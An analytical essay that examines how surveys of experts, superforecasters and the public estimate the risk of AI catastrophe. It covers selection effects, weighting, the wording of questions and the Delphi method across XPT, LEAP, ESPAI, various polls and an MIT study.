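The two groups were furthest apart on AI in percentage points. But nuclear experts' estimates of extinction from nuclear war exceeded superforecasters' by about the same ratio as AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI. So much of the AI gap may have little to do with AI. The people who specialise in a danger may generally be those who fear it, or superforecasters may generally give low probabilities of extinction. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for engineered pathogens and nuclear war. Knowing how neural networks work gives people little reason to fear nuclear war, so this pattern suggests that a general view of the world partly explains the estimates. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, similarly suggests in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what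 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the groups may differ on how fragile or resilient the world is.

The organisers recruited experts partly by contacting organisations that work on existential risk. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked interested people to start by answering questions about their views on these risks. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. If sceptical experts got bored and left sooner than worried ones, the experts' median would have risen, but the dropout rates alone don't show whether this happened.

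Hardly any participants changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for confirmation of their views on questions so distant that a wrong answer would not soon embarrass anyone. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts only about the distant future, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

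Several participants blamed the format for the lack of convergence. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, thought the discussion had reached drastically diminishing returns after a couple of weeks and the organisers had spread it too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant spent about 90 minutes on one pandemic forecast, then waited more than a week for comments from team-mates known only by their usernames. A third recalled someone who held that humanity could not go extinct unless God decided to end the world. These complaints sound fair, but better conditions may not have helped much. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that a later project, in which 22 people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, also produced very little convergence.

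The experts failed to persuade the superforecasters, who have a record of using other people's evidence well. That counts somewhat against the idea that the gap between the two groups consists of facts the experts have learned. But the superforecasters failed to persuade the experts too, so the deadlock doesn't indicate which group was right. It also doesn't show that they disagreed about AI in the near term, since the most and least worried participants gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run questions.

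### A panel recruited differently

LEAP and XPT use the same threshold for a catastrophe, but in 2026 LEAP's median expert put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 5%, compared with 12% for XPT's experts. AI advanced a great deal in the four years between them, and LEAP's experts put the risk by 2050 at 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. If the same people had answered both times, their estimate should probably have gone up.

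The change in recruitment seems the most likely explanation. Murphy and colleagues built their list mainly from public markers of standing: citations, highly rated conference papers, contributions to frontier models, jobs at policy institutes, and *TIME* magazine's lists of influential people in AI. They looked for economists and policy staff as well as computer scientists. They also checked each person for ties to effective altruism, using a deliberately broad definition that included anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Even so, only 14.3% of the list had such ties.

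LEAP also has selection problems. The table shows how many people Murphy and colleagues listed in each group and how many of them had completed at least one survey.

| Group | On the full list | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 11% |

Policy specialists joined at about three times the rate of industry staff. Murphy and colleagues weight the four groups equally, so industry's low turnout doesn't reduce its share of the result, but the 3% of industry staff who joined may differ from those who didn't. Invitees could also nominate others, which led to another 172 invitations, and people tend to nominate those they know.

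To correct for uneven replies, the team used raking, a method that adjusts each person's weight until the panel matches the original list on chosen traits. These traits include age, education, experience and ties to effective altruism. Raking stops any one community from counting for more than its share of the list, and it barely changed the results of LEAP's first three rounds. But those rounds were mostly about AI's progress and adoption, and the weights could matter more on a question about catastrophe. Raking also can't separate what experts know from why they joined the field. If the people with ties to effective altruism are worried because they know more, giving them 14.3% of the weight dilutes the best information on the panel.

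LEAP's eighth wave was the first to repeat a question from its opening round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Such repeats can show whether the views of worried and unworried members converge over time, but the members had already chosen their careers when they joined. To help separate what experts know from why they joined the field, LEAP's most useful step would be to add some people who haven't yet specialised and keep questioning members who leave the field.

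### Selected arguments

Studying AI risk might change people's minds and still mislead them, if the material they study is lopsided. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues, in an essay on his scepticism about AI risk, that a community of capable people has spent years finding and spreading reasons for alarm, while no comparable community has looked for reasons not to worry. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to spend a decade writing about it.

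Suppose that each argument for alarm multiplies a careful reader's odds of catastrophe by 1.2, and each argument against divides them by 1.2. A reader who starts at even odds and meets 20 arguments for and five against ends up at 1.2^15, or about 15 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. But if the imbalance arose only because four times as many people were looking for arguments for alarm, the count is not evidence, and the reader should have stayed at 50%, even if all 25 arguments are sound.

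Experts' reasons for joining the field matter less where readers can check an argument for themselves. An engineer whose job is to find faults in a bridge will find more than a passer-by would, but her reason for looking doesn't make a crack any less real. It also takes only one workable route to disaster to show that something is dangerous, while showing that it is safe means ruling out every route. Selection misleads readers more when each argument is a plausible story that nobody can test, because people then judge by how many stories they have heard and who told them. Much of the case about AI harm by 2100 is of this sort.

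AI companies select people and arguments in the opposite direction, since people who fear AI may stay away and those who join earn a living from it. In Field's survey, people in industry agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated. But there were apparently only 14 of them, and they also most firmly rejected the idea that safety work slows progress and wastes time. Company leaders have mixed incentives too, because a product powerful enough to be dangerous sounds valuable. Murphy and colleagues found that leaders of frontier labs expected human-level AI much sooner than the median expert did. LEAP's ordinary industry members, however, made nearly the same forecasts of progress as its economists and computer scientists.

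People who disagree about AI risk often accuse each other of motivated reasoning. Critics say that safety researchers need the risk to be high to keep their jobs, and that AI developers need it to be low so that regulators don't stop them. Both claims may be true, but because the accusation can be made equally well against either side, it is no guide to how far to correct an estimate, or in which direction.

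### Superforecasters as referees

Because experts may have talked themselves into a view, many people turn to superforecasters instead and conclude that the real risk is nearer 2% than 12%. Superforecasters do have some advantages. Their careers don't depend on the answer, and they are practised at combining other people's opinions, including those of AI researchers, whose survey results they could read. Estimating the chance that AI kills most people also involves judging how governments and armies would respond, which is closer to their usual subject than to a machine-learning researcher's. They are also easier to sample. Murphy and colleagues invited 67 superforecasters and about 60 took part, a much higher rate than in any survey of AI researchers.

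But tournament organisers also selected the superforecasters, for accuracy on questions that settled within a year or two. Things usually change little on such questions, so tournaments reward people who expect little change. Tournament scores are also a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. If events have a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who gives them 0.1% will score slightly better than one who gives them 1% on about 99 questions out of 100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe forecasting tournaments as poorly suited to producing usable forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. This criticism comes from within the field, since Tetlock led the research that made superforecasters famous.

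Their reputation for beating experts also rests partly on uneven comparisons. Some set the average of many superforecasters against individual experts. The average of a group nearly always does better than its typical member, whoever is in the group:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people give 90%, 60% and 30% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Their average forecast is 60%, which has a squared error of 0.16. If this group were scored on its average forecast, three experts who gave the same forecasts but were scored individually would look worse. In the most cited competition, the organisers combined the amateur forecasters' estimates with a purpose-built algorithm and the experts' through a thinly traded prediction market. When both groups used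 prediction markets, they did about equally well.

XPT avoids this fault because it compares medians with medians. Experts and superforecasters performed about equally overall on its 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters may also have lacked knowledge that mattered. McCluskey found that many of his fellow superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Asked why the groups differed, Karger allowed that experts may be biased and that superforecasters may not know enough.

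Not all skilled forecasters give low probabilities, either. In September 2022 Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no catastrophe of any kind happened before AI was advanced enough to attempt a takeover. A takeover needn't kill a tenth of humanity, so this estimate isn't directly comparable with the superforecasters' 2.13%, and 13 forecasters who choose to work together are also a selected group. On LEAP's question about a smaller AI disaster, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did. The two groups disagree mainly about the most extreme outcomes, which nobody has a track record of forecasting.

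Averaging the estimates of XPT's experts and superforecasters doesn't help much, because it treats the two groups as equally trustworthy. The midpoint of their catastrophe estimates is 7%, and averaging the logarithms of the odds gives about 5%. It is more honest to quote both groups' estimates and explain how each group was chosen. For some decisions, it hardly matters which estimate is used. When XPT's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI.

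## Judging forecasts made by the public

Members of the public haven't built careers on AI risk, so career choice can't skew their forecasts as it may skew a safety researcher's. But most of them have never had to estimate the danger numerically, and polls of them can seem to contradict each other. In LEAP, the public gave a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 a 35% chance, while experts gave it 62% and superforecasters 70%. In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 American adults told the polling company YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The public seems calmer than the experts in LEAP but far more alarmed in the YouGov poll.

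### How pollsters find people

In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew Research Center recruits its standing panel by randomly sampling home addresses, according to its report *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. When Pew surveyed the panel about AI in August 2024, 91% of the members it contacted replied. But the cumulative response rate, which also accounts for everyone who turned down the original invitation or later left the panel, was 3%.

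Pew's response rate is lower than that of any ESPAI round, so by the formula for non-response bias, Pew is just as exposed. Pew is protected because people who ignore a letter about joining a general survey panel probably do so for reasons that have little to do with their opinion of AI. Quinnipiac University gets a similar advantage by dialling random telephone numbers.

Opt-in panels consist of people who chose to sign up, usually for small payments. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), YouGov selected 1,128 adult citizens from such a panel to resemble the country. People outside the panel could not be selected, so the result depends heavily on how well YouGov corrects for differences between people who join and people who don't.

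LEAP's public sample is less typical of the public than an ordinary poll's, but its members answer more carefully. Murphy and colleagues started with about 2,600 people on CloudResearch Connect, a platform for paid research, who had already stuck with demanding studies lasting several weeks. They then sought more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education stopped at high school, because both groups were in short supply. About 1,400 people took part, and the median member spent 29 minutes on each survey, roughly double what Pew asks of its panel.

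### What weighting can and can't repair

All these pollsters weight their responses to match the population, much as LEAP does with its experts. YouGov weighted by age, gender, race, education, region, voting history, party and voter registration. LEAP weighted its public sample by age, gender, race, income, education and party. Neither weighted by interest in AI, for which there is no census figure to match.

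Weighting a survey panel by age can leave its average forecast wrong if people interested in AI are more likely to join. Suppose 30% of people in every age group are interested in AI and put the chance of some harm at 50%, while everyone else puts it at 20%. The true average is 29%. If interested people are twice as likely to join the panel, they make up 46% of it, and its average is 34%. If the panel also has too few pensioners, weighting will correct their share, but the overall average will stay at 34% because every age group on the panel has that average.

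Weighting also makes a poll's estimates less precise. YouGov's weights ran from 0.052 to 5.115, so one person's answers could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. The uneven weights raised the margin of error from about 2.9 points to 3.8, as if YouGov had interviewed about 650 people instead of 1,128.

The usual demographic traits are also weak predictors of who is worried. Clearer Thinking, a research group, found that its statistical model, based mostly on demographics, explained only 8% of the variation in people's concern about AI. The standard deviation of the model's predictions is therefore √0.08, or about 0.28, of the standard deviation of actual concern. Even if a sample were a full standard deviation off on the mix of traits that best predicts concern, weighting on those traits would move its average concern by only 0.28 standard deviations. A sample with slightly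 too many graduates therefore won't be badly wrong for that reason, but matching the census is poor evidence that a sample's level of worry matches the public's.

*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports a late-2024 survey that asked the same questions of 1,510 Americans on Prolific, another platform for paid research, and 1,099 from commercial panels recruited to match the census on six traits. After weighting, the two samples still differed significantly on 82% of the questions. The Prolific users were much more familiar with AI (64% had had a conversation with an AI, against 29%) and saw it as less of a threat. Demographics and experience with AI didn't reliably explain the gap. The second sample also came from opt-in panels, so the comparison shows that at least one sample was wrong but doesn't fully settle which.

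Interest in AI doesn't always push worry in the same direction, so readers can't easily correct for it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. In an earlier YouGov poll, 63% of frequent AI users were concerned that it would end humanity, compared with 37% of non-users. Among the Prolific users, those familiar with AI tended to be less worried.

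Differences in self-described knowledge alone may cause only a small error. A panel with twice Quinnipiac's share of people who say they know a great deal, and half its share of people who say they know hardly anything, would overstate the share who are "very concerned" by about two points. But support for banning sentient AI was 57% in the Prolific sample and 66% in the census-matched one, which suggests that panels also differ in ways that nobody is measuring.

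### "Likely" is not a probability

LEAP's 35% is a probability that members of the public gave, while YouGov's 53% is the share of people who chose one of two phrases, and would be the same whether they had in mind a 10% or a 90% chance. The YouGov question, as reported, also had no deadline, so it doesn't yield a forecast.

People seem to use "likely" loosely. In the earlier YouGov poll, 44% thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons, 62% of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. The shares for nuclear weapons and an act of God add up to 132%, so at least 32% of respondents must have given that answer for both. Humanity can only be wiped out once, so if "likely" meant a chance above one half, their probabilities would add up to more than 100%. They more plausibly meant something like "I can see it happening".

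A survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that Americans' median estimate of the chance of AI causing extinction before 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. If YouGov's respondents held the same views, and those with the highest estimates were the ones who said "likely", the threshold for saying "likely" would be just under 15%. This is only a guess, because the two surveys took place at different times, but it is well below 50%.

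Still, vague wording doesn't fully explain the public's alarm about extinction. The public put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 15%, compared with 3% for XPT's experts and 0.38% for its superforecasters. Asking for odds instead of percentages might have lowered the public's figure, but some gap would probably remain.

The public therefore looks more worried than experts about extinction (15% against XPT's 3%) and less worried about a software failure that does $100 billion of damage (35% against 62%). The public's probability for the smaller event is only about twice its probability for extinction, whereas the experts' is about twenty times as high. These ratios are rough because the surveys used different people and deadlines. One likely reason for the difference is that people who know little about a subject avoid very high and very low probabilities. Experts know of many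 ways a software failure could do that much damage, and they also know how hard it is to kill everyone.

The public also expects less from AI in general. Murphy and colleagues found that the median member of the public thought AI would assist with 10% of American work hours by 2030, compared with 18% for the median expert. Someone who expects AI to be less widely used should expect fewer AI accidents.

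SmarterArticles argues that the 53% don't hold their belief as a conviction, because hardly any of them act on it. In February 2026, the largest protest ever organised specifically about AI safety drew about 300 people in London. Inaction is only weak evidence of how likely people think a danger is, though, because they also fail to act on dangers that they take seriously but feel unable to change.

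### Prompted and unprompted answers

Naming AI in the question has a large effect on people's answers. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, with no list to choose from. After weighting, it estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

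| How the question was put | Who answered | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Name three causes of extinction, no list (Rethink Priorities) | British adults, 2024 | 9% |
| Pick up to three from a list (YouGov) | US citizens, 2025 | 16% |
| Say how likely AI is to destroy humanity (YouGov) | US adults, 2025 | 53% |

Rethink Priorities also compared its result with a 2023 YouGov survey that gave people a list of risks, and found a similar jump, though the countries and dates differ. AI was named by 9% of people writing their own answers and chosen by about 17% of people given the list. People given the list chose about two items on average, while nearly everyone writing their own answers filled in all three spaces. That should have lowered the share choosing each risk from the list, and the share for climate change did fall from 58% to 38%. The share for AI almost doubled anyway, so the true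 effect of the prompt is probably larger than the raw figures suggest.

Rethink Priorities offers two speculative explanations. People may not think of AI until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible, in which case a direct poll partly creates the opinion it measures. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case the open question misses an opinion they already held. The first seems more likely to be the main cause, because an anonymous online form should reduce embarrassment.

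Neither format gives a probability. Unprompted answers measure what comes to mind, so a person who thinks AI has a 15% chance of ending humanity could still fill three spaces with war, climate and disease. The 9% is a better guide to how many people regularly worry about AI ending humanity, which matters more for predicting votes than for judging the risk.

### The news in September 2026

In the second week of September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10%, and the heads of the main AI companies backed slower development. SmarterArticles concludes that this "did move the numbers". It bases this on a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First ran for Politico on 13–15 September, also described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In the poll, 17% called the destruction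 of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

Those shares add up to 63%, compared with YouGov's 53%. The difference doesn't show a rise, because "moderate risk" is a weaker phrase than "somewhat likely" and no earlier poll with Politico's wording is available for comparison.

| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
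| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The Quinnipiac University Poll found no real change between March and September, although its figure had risen by 11 points in the year before that. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports the Reuters/Ipsos result, the highest since that series began in March. The poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's sample was about as large, a gap of up to four points between the two could easily be chance. Even if the rise is real, it is small. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. If the rise came entirely from this group, about 4% of them changed their minds.

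Neither question mentions extinction, so people could have become more afraid of it without changing these answers. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers extinction directly, but its two readings are three years apart, so the whole difference can't be attributed to a single week. It does show that the correct weighting can change. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were three points apart, so a sample with too many liberals would have given about the right answer. With a gap of 17 points, replacing conservatives with liberals in a tenth of the sample would overstate concern by 1.7 points.

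A jump in public worry after a week of headlines can reflect attention, new information or both. Someone who had assumed that insiders were relaxed has good reason to adjust on hearing that an Anthropic researcher puts the risk above 10%. Someone who had heard such numbers before has learned little, and may just have the subject on their mind when the pollster calls. Repeating the poll a few months later would help separate the two effects, since attention fades faster than a changed belief, but even a lasting change wouldn't show that the warnings were right.

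### How accurate the public is

The best direct evidence on the public's skill comes from XPT, whose organisers also collected forecasts from a sample of educated members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that these people scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the questions that had settled, or at about the 3rd percentile. The best and worst groups of experts and superforecasters were only 0.18 standard deviations apart.

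The questions covered topics such as AI benchmarks, hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons over two or three years, so the result doesn't show how well the public would forecast AI harm by 2050. It also doesn't show whether the public's forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Among XPT's participants, accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Murphy and colleagues compared members of LEAP's public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other. Giving the better forecasters more weight would therefore have changed LEAP's early results on progress very little.

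Taking the median of XPT participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If the public gained as much, which nobody has shown, its median would still be about 0.8 standard deviations less accurate than a typical single participant. The public could well gain less, because people who get their impressions from the same headlines tend to make the same mistakes, and taking the median doesn't remove those.

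Averaging the public's 35% and the experts' 62% equally gives 48.5%. The standard rule for independent, unbiased forecasts is to weight each in inverse proportion to its average squared error. If the public's average squared error were, hypothetically, four times the experts', the public would get a fifth of the weight and the combined forecast would be about 57%. If the public and the experts tend to make the same errors, the public's share should be smaller still.

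## Checking how the question was put

Researchers can separate the effect of wording from that of selection by asking the same people, or random halves of one group, two versions of a question. They have done both with AI forecasts, and in some cases the wording changed the answers by far more than the gaps between groups usually attributed to selection.

### Percentages and odds

XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed the same sample ten examples of events with known odds, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying by lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. They then asked for answers in the form "a 1-in-X chance". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in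 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The answer about AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. By comparison, XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the same outcome.

The follow-up changed two things at once. It added examples of how small a probability can be, and its new answer format made small probabilities easy to write. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the question, asking for percentages or odds, each with and without the examples.

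The format can matter this much partly because extinction probabilities have no natural limits. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, contrasts them with the population of Tanzania. Someone who has never looked it up can still place it within about five orders of magnitude, because they would have heard if the country were as tiny as Vatican City. Nothing comparable rules out a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or one in a trillion, so people rely on whatever scale and examples are in front of them.

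Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to some extent to the researchers ESPAI surveyed, but AI Impacts doubts that it undermines the survey's 5% median. It argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. The college graduates' answers weaken this argument, because their median for extinction was also 5% and still fell to 1 in 15 million. Unless the tiny odds came almost entirely from people who had started below 5%, some people seem to type 5% when they mean "hardly any chance".

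AI Impacts also argues that if 5% meant less than 1%, the many answers of 10% and 50% would need explaining too. I think this argument supports the mean better than the median. Since the median is 5%, at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less. If all of them meant a tiny chance, the median would be tiny too, even if every higher answer was sincere, but the mean of 16.2% would fall by only about three points.

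AI Impacts also argues that people who think harder about AI risk should lower their estimates, because they come across other small probabilities to compare it with. But researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. This may be because people who were already worried chose to think about it more.

AI Impacts knows of only one experiment that has found the effect, and the lower numbers aren't necessarily more accurate. An answer of 1 in 30 million implies that extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than a given person's death by lightning. Superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, give a probability more than 100,000 times higher. The experiment is a strong reason to distrust precise figures from people who have never considered the question. It is a weaker reason to distrust those of AI researchers, since nobody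 seems to have repeated it with them.

### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving random subsets of ESPAI's respondents different versions of a question. Some researchers estimate when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimate when machines will be able to do this for every *occupation*. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

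Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated until 2116. The gap between the two dates also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. By comparison, the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by two decades.

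Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but the two versions differ in more than one word. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may make automation as a whole seem slower. Some people may also picture physical work only when they think of occupations, or estimate when employers will adopt the machines, although the question asks only what is feasible.

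A smaller change in the question also affects the answers. ESPAI gives half its respondents probabilities and asks for years, and gives the other half years and asks for probabilities. On the task question, the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the first format and after 34 in the second. In the raw answers, the median researcher asked for a date put a 50% chance at 20 years, while the median researcher asked for the probability at 20 years gave 30%.

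In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) merged the task and occupation answers into a single estimate, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that the task date had been reported far more widely than the occupation date. Anyone who quotes only the task date, 2047, is giving the more dramatic of the two results, perhaps without knowing about the other. The date also matters for forecasts of harm, since LEAP's experts consider fast progress more dangerous than slow.

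### What the extinction questions cover

ESPAI's questions about the worst outcomes also vary in wording, although the answers differ much less than the automation dates do. These are the 2023 results:

| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
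| The same, through human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of human-level AI is extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be a more likely cause than all the ways combined. Yet the researchers asked about losing control gave higher answers than those asked about AI advances in general, as in 2022. Naming a mechanism probably makes a disaster easier to imagine. The 9% comes from a question that had people divide 100% among outcomes from good to bad, which may have reminded them to give the good ones some probability.

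Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". AI Impacts chose the phrase to include futures that would in effect be the end of humanity even if some people survived. It is unclear whether a permanent dictatorship run with AI would qualify, or a comfortable world in which machines make every important decision. AI Impacts acknowledges that the answers don't show how much of the probability is for literal extinction. It suspects the share is low, because some researchers mentioned other risks in their written comments. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment 4% would answer 5%. A headline reporting that answer as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity would overstate the researcher's estimate by a factor of five.

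### Forecasting the panel

One of LEAP's questions had a subtler problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute can score the answers against that vote and reward accuracy. But a forecast of how the panel will vote isn't the same as the probability that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid. A member who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it moderate, should answer 75% for slow.

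Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the Institute revised both its report and the post after critics objected to how it had presented the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also argues that even the slow scenario describes something close to AGI. The Institute describes AI in that scenario as only a capable assistant to human workers. If the critic is right, panel members who expect less progress had no scenario to choose that matched their view, and LEAP's figures for harm under "slow" progress assume faster progress than the label suggests.

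### Eighteen risks at 10%

In 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, reported the estimates of 272 experts. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says the 18 risks "carry" this probability of catastrophe. The paper more carefully describes the figures as averages of what the experts believe, not as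 real-world frequencies.

It is tempting to combine the 18 figures. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85

If they overlapped completely, so that one disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance would be 10%. The truth depends on how many separate dangers the headings describe:

| Separate, independent dangers among the 18 | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
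|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 18 | 85% |

With the study's actual figures, the minimum is higher, at 21.5%, because the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. The experts didn't estimate the combined chance, and the paper warns against inferring a high one from the results, since the outcomes are probably correlated.

The headings overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT Sloan explains that competitive dynamics, a third heading, is a condition that can intensify other risks, so a rushed release that led to an attack with that weapon could count three times.

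The count of 18 risks above 10% depends on how finely the study divided them. Splitting weapons from cyberattacks might have raised it to 19, and merging the overlapping headings would have lowered it. Splitting can also raise the total probability that people assign, because each heading prompts them to think of ways things could go wrong, much as mentioning loss of control raised the answers in ESPAI.

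### How a Delphi panel reaches its answers

The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees members' anonymous answers between rounds. The method is common in this field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a review that found 13 Delphi studies of AI's future between 2014 and 2024.

In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. In October and again in November, the organisers showed them the spread of the panel's ratings along with the anonymous comments, and let them revise their ratings. The organisers also supplied summaries of the comments, and AI wrote at least some of these summaries. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

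Anonymity keeps junior members of a panel from deferring to famous ones, and revision lets someone who misunderstood a definition correct their rating. But people also move towards the group's answer just because it is the group's. Suppose every expert moves 30% of the way to the average in each of two revisions for this reason alone. The spread of answers shrinks to 0.7 × 0.7, or about half, of its original size, while the average stays the same. An outsider would think the panel was approaching agreement, though nobody had learned anything about AI.

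Dropouts can have the same effect if people with unusual views are the ones who tire of explaining them. The form already contained each expert's earlier answers. This works in the opposite direction, because leaving a number alone takes less effort than changing it.

The experts still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were, so they can't have conformed completely. But any conformity is a reason to be wary of the study's margins of error. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, but this kind of interval assumes that the experts' ratings are independent, and by November they had twice seen one another's ratings.

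### MIT's figures beside LEAP's

LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance to a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a one-in-four chance by 2031, directly after a sentence about when such an event would happen if one happens at all. If the same condition applies to the one-in-four figure, the chance of an event by 2031 is 0.62 × 0.25, or about 16%, rather than the 25% that a reader who missed the condition would quote. The 16% is approximate because it comes from multiplying two medians.

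Almost any disaster that met MIT's threshold of a million deaths would also meet LEAP's threshold of 50, and both studies set the financial threshold at $100 billion. If the two panels held the same views, LEAP's figure should be higher, but its 16% is below the figure MIT's experts gave for dangerous capabilities alone. A reader should compare the questions before concluding that MIT recruited more worried people.

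| | MIT's Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | More than 1 million | 50 |
| Financial loss needed | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Intangible harms | Count | Not part of the definition |
| What people forecast | A level of harm over five years | An event |
| Condition | No additional AI-specific safeguards | None |
| Number of questions | 24 | One |
| Reported figure | Mean | Median |

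Intangible harms could account for much of the gap. MIT FutureTech, the MIT research group behind the study, lists ten types of harm, including lost privacy and damage to democracy, and told the experts to rate each risk by the highest level that any type reached. If each type had an independent 2% chance of reaching the catastrophic level, a single risk would have an 18% chance of doing so. A given level may also be more severe for some types of harm than for others. MIT FutureTech concedes that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. People may also find "global loss of privacy" much easier to picture by 2030 than a million deaths.

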